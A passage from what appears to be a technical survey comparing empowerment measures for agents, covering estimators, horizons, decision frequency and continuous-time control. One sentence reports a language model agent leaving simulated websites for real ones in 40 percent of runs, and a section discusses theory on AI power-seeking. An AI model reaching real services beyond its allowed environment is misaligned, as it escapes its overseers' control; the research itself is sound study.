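Without this part, the shortfall in a noisy world grows with the length of the trajectory. Kwon's first correction learns both transition probabilities, which requires knowing how many states there are. The second doesn't require that number, because it adds a little noise to the states and fits a Gaussian mixture to them.

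All the algorithms, original and corrected, reached the maximum without noise, but only the corrected ones reached it with noise. In a noisy grid with 35 rooms, the original algorithm failed to reach the distant rooms, while the version with bell curves reached every room. When Kwon added an external reward of 100 for one room and 1 for each of the others, only the corrected agent found the best strategy.

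But Kwon's trajectories include the final state, so knowing the trajectory leaves no uncertainty about where it ended. The corrected target is then the entropy of the final state, which Kwon also used to score the algorithms. This entropy counts all the variety that noise produces as empowerment. If the walker's moves went the wrong way half the time, it would have no control, but the entropy of its final cell after two moves would still be 1.5 bits. Process empowerment does subtract the noise in the last step.

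### Later methods and the outcomes they count

Later, *The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) gave the decoder a memory of everything the agent had observed, so that two routes to the same final state count as different. The agent could push on each of the 81 pixels of a small image to move three overlapping patches, and it had to convey one of 256 options through the movements it caused. The decoder recovered the option after a median of 9 steps, compared with 179 for a baseline. The patches were in exactly the same position at two different moments, but the preceding movements had conveyed different options.

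In DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), the decoder must instead recognize the option from any single state the agent passes through. DIAYN draws options uniformly and also rewards random-looking actions. When Božić and colleagues tried to replicate it with 50 options, it worked for a simulated hopping robot, but none of the options made a simulated cheetah run. The cheetah held still in various poses, some on its back, and the decoder could still distinguish the options well because small differences between poses were enough. The hopper couldn't do the same because an episode ended as soon as it fell.

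Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, explain how such differences can distort the measure. In a continuous world without noise, two options whose paths never meet are perfectly distinguishable, however close the paths are. With K options, the information then reaches its maximum almost everywhere and no longer separates good states from bad ones. Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, so that only options with clearly different futures count as different. Their method learns only from recorded data. It predicts each option's future with a learned model and computes the information from those predictions, so errors in the model could make the estimate too high or too low.

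More information also doesn't guarantee more useful choices. Ji and colleagues prove that a state in a continuous world can have unlimited empowerment even when an agent there can barely adapt to a new reward.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* uses learned options, which it calls skills, to find states with high empowerment. One policy practises the skills, and a second policy moves toward states where the estimated empowerment for those skills is high. Each episode begins with the second policy and then switches to a skill. The decoder in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) identified skills from single steps, and this method adapts it to work with states a random number of steps apart.

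In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agent completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run after a billion training steps. The best earlier methods that explored without an external reward completed about 5.5 with the same training. The agent gathered materials, made tools and, early in training, built shelters when enemies appeared. The estimate counted only the agent's inventory as the outcome, because otherwise the agent could gain empowerment by controlling its own hunger or injuries. With a simulated ant with 42 measured quantities, one variant of the method produced high information values from tiny movements, as had happened with the cheetah.

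*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) describes a method called Skillset Empowerment that gives a tighter bound but requires more computation, because it estimates the information for potentially thousands of slightly altered versions of the current policy.

With perfect learning, these methods would measure different quantities:

| Method | What the decoder identifies | What the decoder sees | Quantity |
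|---|---|---|---|
| Gregor and colleagues, explicit | the option | the final state | policy-choice empowerment |
| Gregor and colleagues, implicit | each action | the history and the final state | directed information to the endpoint |
| Kwon | the whole trajectory | the final state | entropy of the final state |
| Binas and colleagues | the option | all observations | directed information to the path |
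| DIAYN | the option | one state along the way | information about a state at a random moment |
| *Scaling Empowered Agents* | the option | a state at a random later time | policy-choice empowerment with a random end |

The method of Garg and colleagues has the same target as *Scaling Empowered Agents*, but for a fixed number of options. The explicit algorithm and DIAYN also have a limited number of options, so their values may be below the true maximum.

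### Estimates from what an agent actually does

Some researchers drop the maximum over hypothetical policies and measure effective empowerment, the influence an agent has as it actually behaves.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) do this for a person whom a robot assists. They estimate I(A;S⁺|s), where s is the current state, A is the person's next action and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The robot tries to maximize the sum of these values over time, with later values counting for less. In a grid world with obstacles and in the cooking game Overcooked, robots trained this way assisted better than those using earlier methods.

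The source is a single action, not a whole policy. Choosing an action and then carrying on as usual is one way of choosing a policy, so the true value never exceeds policy-choice empowerment for the same outcome. It can be far lower, and it is zero in any state where the person always takes the same action. Myers and colleagues equate their quantity with the largest divergence between the futures of one action and the average future, but this holds only if the person's actions follow the maximizing distribution.

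They also prove that high values guarantee a minimum average reward if the person acts approximately rationally, the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and the horizon is long enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a person with a few strong preferences, because their goals aren't spread evenly.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same quantity to language models that act in text-based worlds, averaged over the states each agent encounters. The method learns one score for how well an observation and an action together match a later observation, and another for how well the first observation alone matches it. The estimate is the first score minus the second. Both scores come from lower bounds, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

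In two simple games where Song and colleagues could also calculate the value directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On simulated websites, the estimate rose with task performance in three of four domains. When an agent had to find a password and log in, the estimate averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. True values can't be negative, so the −0.09 reflects error in the approximation.

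Some high empowerment scores had little to do with ability. In a customer service test where all the models did badly, the weaker ones scored higher because they invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. One model's score also rose because it left the simulated websites for real ones in 40 percent of its runs. These actions affected what the agents saw next, so the measure worked as defined, but the effects were irrelevant to the task.

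A hidden goal can also give an action credit for what later actions do. Suppose an agent hums before it walks to the library and stays silent before it walks to the station. If the recorded state leaves out the goal, whether the agent hums gives one bit of information about its destination, although humming has no effect on where it goes. The agent influences its destination through its later steps. Song and colleagues gave their agents varied goals and left them out of the estimate, so a high score for an action may partly reflect the agent's plan.

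## How a longer horizon changes each measure

The examples so far mostly used horizons of a few steps. Over longer horizons, the gap between the measures can grow large, even if the time between decisions stays the same.

### A line without noise

An agent on an endless line can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right. After n steps it can be in any of 2n + 1 cells, so every endpoint measure gives log₂(2n + 1) bits. Each of its 3ⁿ action sequences produces a different path, so the path measure gives n·log₂ 3 bits.

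| Steps | Endpoint measures | Path measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 4.39 bits | 15.8 bits |
| 100 | 7.65 bits | 158 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.97 bits | 1,585 bits |

Each extra step adds one cell at each end of the range but triples the number of paths. After ten steps, 59,049 paths lead to 21 endpoints. The eleventh step adds 0.13 bits to the endpoint value and the 101st adds 0.014, while every step adds 1.58 bits to the path value.

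Over n steps, the path measure can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of actions, and it grows that fast only if the agent can keep making distinguishable moves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives the example of a robot that either unlocks four rooms or connects a board of seven switches. On the path measure, the rooms score log₂(4n + 1) bits and the board scores 3n, so at thirty steps the useless board scores 83 bits more. On an endpoint measure, the board never exceeds 7 bits, because seven switches have only 128 settings.

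### Wind that the agent can correct

In a windy version of the line, a gust may push the agent after each move, one cell left or one cell right, each with probability 0.1. The agent sees its position after every step, and a single move can cancel a gust.

With a fixed sequence, the final position is the sum of the moves plus the sum of the gusts. The moves can add up to any whole number from −n to n. The gusts are independent and each has a variance of 0.2, so their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.2n), or about 0.45√n. Two intended endpoints are easy to tell apart only if they differ by a few of these standard deviations. The range of endpoints grows in proportion to n and the spacing they need grows in proportion to √n, so the number of distinguishable endpoints grows in proportion to √n. For long horizons, the standard formula for a channel with a limited input range and Gaussian noise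 divides the range by 4.13 standard deviations, which gives about 1.08√n endpoints.

An agent that reacts can pick a target cell, walk there and undo each gust with its next move. It has no move left to undo the last gust, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up. It can't reliably reach targets very close to the ends of the range, but their share of all targets shrinks toward zero as n grows. Policy-choice empowerment is therefore about log₂(2n) − 0.92 bits, equivalent to 1.06n distinguishable endpoints. No policy can do better in the long run, because none can correct the last gust.

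| Steps | Open-loop | Policy-choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 bits | 6.7 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.8 bits | 13.4 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 bits | 20.0 bits | 9.9 bits |

The gap is log₂ n − log₂ √n, or half of log₂ n, apart from a small constant. The walker with two noisy moves gained only 0.03 bits from reacting, but over a long horizon its gain would grow at the same rate. Salge and colleagues' guess that feedback would make little difference is therefore most likely to hold over short horizons.

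The other closed-loop endpoint measures converge on the same value. Process empowerment, which subtracts only the noise in the last step, also approaches log₂(2n) − 0.92 bits, and directed information to the endpoint lies between process empowerment and policy-choice empowerment. The path measure is almost exactly one bit per step, and reacting does not increase it, as with the walker.

### A ledge between two cliffs

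A shorter version of the windy line has eleven cells, from −5 to 5, with a cliff beyond each end. An agent that falls stays at the bottom. If the agent starts in the middle and must choose all its actions in advance, its safest plan is to stay put at every step, but the wind still eventually carries it over the edge. The probability that it is still on the line is 0.64 after 100 steps and 0.0014 after 1,000.

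The open-loop value can't exceed the entropy of whether the agent has fallen, plus the probability of survival times log₂ 11. This limit is below 0.02 bits at 1,000 steps and approaches zero as the horizon grows. An agent that reacts can stay near −3, 0 or 3 indefinitely, or walk off the edge. These four outcomes don't overlap, so its policy-choice empowerment is at least 2 bits at 1,000 steps and beyond.

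On the endless line, errors slow the growth of the open-loop value but don't reverse it. On the ledge, one uncorrected error can permanently end the agent's influence, as it did in the stone crossing. A longer horizon can lower an endpoint value only if the agent has no safe way to wait, because otherwise it could wait for the extra step and then carry out the shorter plan.

### Saturation

Replace the cliffs with walls and remove the wind. Over short horizons the middle of the line scores higher than the ends, but the lead disappears:

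| Steps | End cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.00 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 5 | 2.58 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 7 | 3.00 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 10 or more | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |

In a finite, deterministic world where the agent can stay put and can get from any state to any other, every state has the same empowerment, log₂ of the number of states, once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every state from wherever it starts. An agent that follows empowerment then has no reason to prefer one state over another. Salge and colleagues describe this for a maze with 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps, and call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent finds no structure in its world. A one-step horizon can be too short, because an agent in the middle of a tiny closed room can score as high as one in an open field.

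Letting the agent react doesn't prevent saturation. In a deterministic world, the open-loop and closed-loop endpoint measures are identical. In a noisy world, a reacting agent that can reach any state and hold it will score about the same wherever it starts. The path measure still ranks the middle of the walled line above the ends. The middle's lead grows to 1.95 bits and stays there, while both values rise by about 1.55 bits per step. But path values can also be the same in every state. Salge and colleagues point out that this would happen if the agent's sensor recorded every past action, because all action sequences would then be distinguishable everywhere.

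In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) saw open-loop saturation in a grid world, where the values were almost uniform across cells at 32 steps. They trained agents to seek cells with high empowerment before training them to reach particular goals. This pre-training most reduced the data needed for the goal training when the horizon was intermediate. To avoid searching for that horizon, they summed the open-loop values for all horizons, multiplying each successive one by a further factor λ. A saturated horizon adds the same amount to every cell, so the ranking of cells depends on the shorter horizons. Performance depended strongly on the horizon n but hardly at all on λ, which they set to 0.95.

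### When the effects of actions fade

On the line, a step to the left has a permanent effect unless the agent reverses it. Suppose instead that a spring pulls the agent back, so that it keeps only 90 percent of its distance from the center at each step, and that it can push itself by at most one unit per step in either direction. Its distance from the center is then limited to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units, and it can reach 90 percent of that in 22 steps.

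The effects of old gusts also fade. If each gust has a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the accumulated error levels off at 0.23 units. Open-loop empowerment levels off at about 4.4 bits and policy-choice empowerment at about 5.6, so the gap stays near 1.2 bits however long the horizon. The path measure still grows steadily because it includes each effect before that effect fades.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same leveling-off for open-loop control of linear systems, where only a recent window of the control signal affected the final state. They call the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment and suggest that a system's dynamics may supply a natural value for it. Empowerment stops changing beyond such a horizon, but the horizon may be a poor choice for ranking states, because the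 effect of the starting state fades along with the effects of the actions.

A limited energy supply changes the result again. According to *Capacity of Control for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2019), the capacity of a power-limited controller falls to zero over an infinite horizon if the accumulated noise grows without limit, but stays finite in stable systems. The windy line would show the same decline if the agent could make only 100 moves in total, because it could never aim for a cell more than 100 cells away, while the spread caused by the wind would keep growing.

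In unstable systems, the effects of small pushes grow over time. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, split the horizon into the time during which the agent acts, a gap, and the time during which its effects count. For a single action and a very long gap, empowerment depends on how fast the effects of small pushes grow or fade in the directions the agent controls. They tested three versions on a pendulum with a weak motor, using a horizon of half a second. All three swung the pendulum upright, after about 13, 10 and 10 seconds respectively, and kept it there. A horizon can therefore be far shorter than the task if the values it produces rise along the way.

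### Is the horizon arbitrary?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and ignores the agent's discount rate γ. An agent that discounts multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future. They propose a different measure, POWER, which averages over many possible reward functions R:

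POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts optimally for R. The formula leaves out the reward for s itself, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

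Practice in the field supports the complaint about the horizon n. For each experiment, Jung and colleagues "informally determined" the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect.

Turner and colleagues give two kinds of counterexample. In the first kind, empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is even or odd, so it has no limit as n grows. Suppose an agent must alternate between a hall and any of four rooms. From the hall, it has 2 bits of empowerment at odd horizons and none at even ones. In the second kind, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. Suppose an agent walks through one of two corridors into one of two rooms. In building A, each corridor leads to a different room, and in building B, each corridor leads to both rooms. The agent has two possible locations after each step in either building, so its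 empowerment is 1 bit in both, but it can choose the corridor and the room independently only in building B.

Letting the agent react solves neither problem, because these worlds are deterministic. Counting paths solves the second problem, giving 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second. It also stops the alternation in the hall, where it gives 2, 2, 4, 4 bits and so on, but that series has no limit either. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, with the agent restricted to stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If these policies are deterministic, a finite world has only finitely many of them, so the capacity has a limit. In the hall, the agent would have to choose the same room every time, so its value would be 2 bits at every horizon.

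Ji and colleagues answer the complaint about discounting. In their version of policy-choice empowerment, the trial continues after each step with probability γ, and only the final state counts. The trial lasts 1 step on average for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95. The value from the hall is 2γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1. The two buildings still score the same because the final observation reveals either the corridor or the room but never both.

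We can address both complaints by multiplying the value of the next state by γ in the recursion for the path measure. The first building then scores 1 bit and the second 1 + γ bits. From the hall, the total is 2/(1 − γ²) bits, which is finite for γ < 1. Multiplying this total by 1 − γ gives an average that approaches 1 bit per step as γ approaches 1.

All of these versions still require choosing a timescale, through γ instead of n. In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, a wall with a door divides the space. The middle of each half scores highest at γ = 0.5, while the door scores highest at γ = 0.95. If the agent has a task with a known discount rate, that rate is a principled choice for γ, but empowerment is often meant for agents without a task, which have no such rate.

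POWER has the same limitation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes short-term from long-term POWER and proves that at γ = 1 no action leads to more POWER than staying put. POWER also saturates as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

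Turner and colleagues also prefer POWER because it is defined through the rewards an agent could earn. Empowerment is not defined this way at any horizon, and the two measures can rank states differently. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the agent can reliably bring about either of two outcomes from one state, but can only partly control which of three outcomes it gets from another. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but if rewards are drawn at random without favoring any outcome, the agent can expect to earn more from the second.

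## How often the agent may choose

A longer horizon gives actions more time to take effect. An agent can also make more choices within the same horizon. Two thermostats may both have a horizon of one day, but if one can switch the heating once an hour and the other once a second, the faster one makes 3,600 times as many decisions.

### A ceiling that rises by itself

Every measure so far except process empowerment is at most n·log₂|A| bits when the agent makes n choices from a finite set A of actions. For a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off, this limit over one day is 24 bits if it chooses every hour and 86,400 bits if it chooses every second, even with the same heater and room.

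How close the agent comes to the ceiling depends on the world. Suppose a cart can roll left or right at one metre per second or stand still, and it chooses n times in one second. It always ends within a metre of its starting point, and its possible end positions are 1/n metres apart, so there are 2n + 1 possible positions. The endpoint values are therefore the same as on the endless line, reaching 10.97 bits for a thousand choices, although the cart's range doesn't grow. If a sensor rounds the cart's position to the nearest ten centimetres, there are only 21 possible readings, and the endpoint value never exceeds 4.39 bits.

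If the strength of an action can vary continuously and there is no noise, even a single decision can carry unlimited information. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) therefore uses the logarithm of the volume of states that a robot can reach without a collision. This measure allows every continuous control signal, so it has no decision interval. Switching from metres to centimetres adds a constant to every value, so only differences between states matter. The measure still needs a horizon, and the paper suggests the time the robot takes to stop from its top speed, because over a much longer horizon every sampled trajectory may end in a collision. On 100 simulated maps, drones trained with this measure in their reward succeeded 89 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a drone trained without it.

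### A particle pushed against random drift

With noise and a limited energy supply, the value in bits stays finite. Suppose an agent pushes a particle along a line for one second while random drift also moves it:

dx = u dt + σ dW

In a short time dt, the push u moves the particle by u dt, and the drift moves it by a random amount with variance σ² dt, which adds up to σ² over the whole second. The agent can push in either direction with any strength, but the expected value of its energy, u² integrated over the second, can't exceed 15σ². It makes n equally spaced choices, holds each push until the next choice, and always sees where the particle is.

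If the agent plans every push in advance, only the total displacement affects the final position. A steady push gives the largest displacement for a given energy, so the planned displacement can have a variance of 15σ². The capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise and limited energy is ½·log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance), which here is ½·log₂ 16 = 2 bits. This holds for every n, because the push is constant in the best plan.

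The path measure counts the position after each interval. An interval lasts 1/n seconds and gets an nth of the energy, so the pushes move the particle by an amount with variance 15σ²/n², against a drift variance of σ²/n. The ratio is 15/n, and the n intervals together give

(n/2)·log₂(1 + 15/n)

As n grows, this approaches 15/(2 ln 2) = 10.82 bits.

An agent that reacts can aim for a target and spend some of its energy on undoing the drift. Quick corrections are expensive because energy depends on the square of the push. If j decisions remain after a gust, spreading the correction evenly over all of them costs only 1/j as much as making it in one. Among policies whose pushes depend linearly on the target and on past drift, the best one leaves a fraction m/(m + j) of that gust uncorrected, for some m above 0. Its endpoint value is the maximum over m of

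½·log₂(1 + n(15 − N)/V)

where N is the sum of j/(m + j)² and V is the sum of (m/(m + j))², both for j from 0 to n − 1. The agent spends Nσ² on corrections, and drift with variance Vσ²/n remains at the end. At the best m, the sum of 1/(m + j) over the same range is exactly 15, and the value simplifies to ½·log₂(1 + n/m).

With four decisions, the best m is about 0.075. The agent spends 1.65σ² of its energy on corrections, which lowers the final drift variance from σ² to 0.25σ². Almost all of the remaining drift comes after the last decision. The signal is then 53 times as strong as the noise, and the value is 2.88 bits.

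| Decisions in one second | Fixed plan, endpoint | Linear reacting policies, endpoint | Path measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 4 | 2.00 bits | 2.88 bits | 4.50 bits |
| 16 | 2.00 bits | 3.78 bits | 7.63 bits |
| 100 | 2.00 bits | 4.98 bits | 10.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.00 bits | 6.46 bits | 10.74 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 bits | 10.21 bits | 10.82 bits |

Nonlinear policies may do better than linear ones, so policy-choice empowerment lies between the last two columns. Both columns approach 10.82 bits, so policy-choice empowerment does too.

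The endpoint value rises only because the agent reacts. The path value rises because the agent makes more separate pushes, each with a visible result. It would be the same if the agent followed a fixed plan, as it was for the walker.

The gain from reacting grows so slowly because corrections use energy. Undoing almost all the drift takes about σ²·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) of energy, which grows like the logarithm of n. While this is well below the energy supply of 15σ², doubling n roughly halves the drift left at the end and adds a little under half a bit of empowerment. At about 1.8 million decisions, full correction would use up the supply, so the agent has to leave more of the drift uncorrected and empowerment levels off.

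Frequent corrections also require very strong pushes. With a million decisions, the last push is typically almost 900σ, compared with 3.9σ for the fixed plan. A limit on the motor's force would therefore stop the growth much earlier.

Process empowerment has no limit in this example, because it subtracts only the drift in the last interval, whose variance σ²/n shrinks toward zero as the number of intervals n grows. Even if nobody pushes the particle, process empowerment is ½·log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for 16 intervals and about 10 bits for a million. A researcher could therefore raise it as high as they like by recording the particle more often.

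### The limit in continuous time

Weissman, Kim and Permuter (2011), in *Directed Information, Causal Estimation, and Communication in Continuous Time*, extended Massey's measure to signals that can change at any instant. They proved that, for a signal in white Gaussian noise, directed information in nats is half the expected squared error, added up over time, of continuously estimating the signal from the output so far. The noise must have unit strength, so for the particle the signal is u/σ. The result holds even if the signal reacts to the output.

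This gives a simple proof that 10.82 bits is the maximum for the particle. An observer who always guesses that the push is zero has a total expected squared error of at most 15. The best observer does at least as well, so directed information can't exceed 7.5 nats, or 10.82 bits, however often the agent chooses.

Weissman and colleagues also considered cutting two continuous signals into blocks and applying Massey's sum to the blocks. Cutting the same signals into shorter blocks never raises the sum and may lower it. A long block can contain both an observation and the action it prompted, so the agent's reactions within a block count as influence. If the input copies the output after a short delay, like the agent that copied a coin toss, the sum is sure to be zero only if the blocks are no longer than the delay. Anyone estimating an agent's influence from recorded data should therefore record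 at least as often as the agent can react.

### Why a radio receiver does better than the particle

The path measure at n = 4 is 4.50 bits, and a known communication method achieves exactly this value. The comparison with steering is natural because Liu and Elia found in *Gaussian Channels with Feedback* that feedback communication, estimation and control have the same fundamental limits.

Gallager and Nakiboğlu (2008), in *Variations on a theme by Schalkwijk and Kailath*, explain the method through an earlier version by Peter Elias. The sender transmits a number, and noise changes it. The sender learns through feedback what arrived and works out the receiver's error. It then enlarges this error to use the full energy available and transmits it. The receiver shrinks what arrives by a known factor and uses it to correct the first estimate. They repeat this, and each round divides the variance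 of the remaining error by 1 + S, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. Schalkwijk and Kailath's version first sends one of M possible messages as a signal level, then uses the remaining rounds to tell the receiver the noise in that first transmission.

With the particle's energy and four rounds, S is 15/4, so the error variance falls by a factor of 4.75⁴ = 509. That gives ½·log₂ 509 = 4.50 bits. The corresponding factor for the steering agent is only 54.

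A push that is ten times too strong moves the particle ten times too far, and nothing scales that movement back down, because the final position is the sum of all the movements with equal weight. An observer who recorded every position could apply the right weights afterwards, which is why the path measure can match the communication method.

With enough small steps, the difference disappears. For a channel with unlimited bandwidth, Schalkwijk and Kailath used a number of steps that grows exponentially with the capacity. With the particle's energy, that would be e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million steps, and linear steering reaches 10.55 bits with that many decisions. Gallager and Nakiboğlu show that a receiver who weights the signals can get essentially the same guarantee with 6·15² = 1,350 steps.

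These results depend on perfect feedback and on signals of unlimited strength. If the feedback is noisy, the probability of error falls much more slowly. Similarly, a steering agent with a blurred sensor would waste energy correcting drift that never happened.

The particle's gusts are independent of each other, but real wind often persists. *Feedback Capacity of Stationary Gaussian Channels* (Fay and Sabag, 2026) proves that a version of the method is still optimal for a large class of correlated noise, including gusts that fade at a constant rate. The proof closes a gap in an earlier proof.

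### Fixed plans without a decision interval

In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin and colleagues calculate open-loop empowerment for control signals that can change at any instant. They assume linear dynamics, Gaussian noise in the system and its sensor, and a Gaussian control signal with limited total energy. If the state has d dimensions, they need only d patterns of pushing for each control input, although infinitely many are possible. Water-filling then divides the energy among these patterns, favoring those that stand out most from the noise. The particle has one dimension and one useful pattern, the steady push, so its empowerment is again 2 bits.

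Three simulated linear systems had time constants, which measure how slowly a system responds, of 0.6, 1.3 and 3 seconds. Empowerment peaked at shorter horizons in the faster systems. As the time constant fell toward zero, empowerment approached 1.98 bits rather than zero, because the effects of noise faded as quickly as those of control.

They also state that, for very short horizons, empowerment falls to zero in proportion to the horizon. The particle is a counterexample if the total energy is fixed. Over T seconds, a steady push with energy 15σ² gives a displacement variance of 15σ²T, while the drift variance is σ²T. The ratio is 15, so empowerment is 2 bits however short the horizon is. The statement is correct if the agent's power (energy per second) is limited, because the available energy then shrinks with the horizon.

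For nonlinear systems, Tiomkin and colleagues used a linear approximation in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024). They treat the pushes and the noise as small Gaussian disturbances around the path the system would follow without control, and again fix the total energy. For the pendulum from the last section, they calculated the open-loop value over half a second, repeatedly halving the time step, for three states: upright and at rest, hanging at rest, and swinging through the lowest point at 5 radians per second. In each case, the value approached a finite limit, with an error roughly proportional to the step.

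This convergence is weak evidence about agents that react. A fixed plan for the particle gains nothing from extra decisions, but a linear reacting policy that makes 1,000 decisions per second has only 60 percent of the value it approaches as decisions become more frequent.

The calculation's time step is also separate from the interval at which the simulated agent acts. In the single-pendulum test, the motor could exert at most 1 newton metre of torque, while gravity exerted up to 9.8, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The method also raised and balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links, and a pole on a moving cart. In all three tests, the agent chose each action based on its current state, to increase a score calculated as if later pushes would follow a fixed plan. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that increasing the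 score step by step in this way could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), members of the same research group, tried a harder case, a simulated hopping robot. The older method gave very noisy values for this robot and failed to stabilize it. That method measures the effects of small random pushes around doing nothing, while the new one measures them around the robot's planned actions. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. With the new method, it recovered from a fall without any task reward and settled into a stable crouch. On pendulum tasks with a reward only near the upright position, combining empowerment with the reward matched or exceeded the success rate of either alone.

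A robot that replans after every action reacts constantly, but its score for each plan doesn't account for future replanning. The particle's agent would score 2 bits on this measure no matter how often it replanned.

### Bits per window, decision, second or joule

The right unit depends on the question. The values below are for the particle's linear reacting policies, in units where σ² is one joule and the agent uses 15 joules.

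| Unit | Question it answers | 1 decision | 16 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per window | How much can the agent determine by a deadline? | 2.00 | 3.78 | 6.46 |
| Bits per decision | How much does each choice contribute on average? | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| Bits per second | How quickly can the agent exert influence? | 2.00 | 3.78 | 6.46 |
| Bits per joule | How much influence does the agent get for its energy? | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

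Bits per window is the safest unit for comparing agents that choose at different rates, provided their windows last the same amount of clock time. Ranking them by bits per decision would put the agent with one decision at the top, although it has the least control over the outcome.

Bits per second suits the path measure, which can keep growing in proportion to time. Endpoint measures usually grow more slowly, so the rate is misleading for them. On the endless line, an agent that moves once per second has 0.44 bits per second over ten seconds and 0.011 over a thousand. The rate can also change within a window. If the particle's agent chooses one steady push, the position carries 1 bit about that choice after a fifth of a second and 2 bits after a full second. Weissman and colleagues proved that speeding up or slowing down the clock does not change the total directed information, so a recording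 played at double speed has the same total bits but twice as many per second.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines empowerment per joule as the highest achievable ratio of information to expected energy. For the particle, this ratio is higher when the agent pushes less. With a fixed plan and E joules, empowerment is ½·log₂(1 + E) bits, so the ratio is 0.13 bits per joule for E = 15 and 0.5 for E = 1. It approaches its maximum of 0.72 as E approaches zero. Reacting policies and the path measure have the same maximum for every n, so the maximum does not measure the benefit of choosing more often.

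Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of empowerment against energy, along with the horizon, the sampling period and the energy the system uses when idle. They also recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule where speed matters, and counting the energy used for sensing and computation as well as for movement. If each of the particle agent's decisions uses an extra 0.1 joules, the agent gets 0.13 bits per joule with one decision, 0.23 with 16 and 0.20 with 100. Beyond a few dozen decisions per second, the extra influence no longer makes up for the energy used in deciding.

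## Fast and slow sub-agents in one system

An agent can also save effort by dividing its decisions between a part that chooses rarely and a part that chooses often. A walking robot may pick a destination once a minute and adjust its legs a hundred times a second. In the simplest model, a planner issues a subgoal every k clock ticks, and a controller acts on every tick. The controller observes the current subgoal and the state of the world.

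To measure the planner's empowerment, we must first fix a policy for the controller. For each state s and subgoal g, that policy determines the probability p(s′|s,g) that the world is in state s′ after k ticks. The planner then faces an ordinary world in which one step takes k ticks, so all the earlier definitions apply. To measure the controller's empowerment, we fix the planner's rule for issuing subgoals and treat the current subgoal as part of the state.

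Each sub-agent is therefore part of the other's environment, and its empowerment depends on what we assume the other does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* averages a robot's actions into the transition probabilities, so the person's empowerment is always relative to one particular robot policy. Capdepuy uses the term "interference" for the effect of one agent's choices on the other's channel. An agent's empowerment can depend on the other agent's policy but not on its own, because empowerment is already a maximum over everything the agent could do.

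Suppose the planner gives a controller on the endless line the subgoal of being back at its starting cell in four ticks. If the controller always reaches its subgoal, it can be in any of five cells after two ticks, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits over two ticks but zero over four. If the subgoal is four cells to the right, only one route gets there in time, and the controller's empowerment is zero throughout. If the controller may ignore the subgoal, it can be in any of nine cells after four ticks, and its empowerment is 3.17 bits whatever the subgoal is.

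### Different speeds on the line

On the noiseless line, one agent chooses a move (left, right or stay) on every tick, while another chooses every four ticks and repeats its move in between. Over 12 ticks, the slow agent makes three decisions and can end only at −12, −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 or 12.

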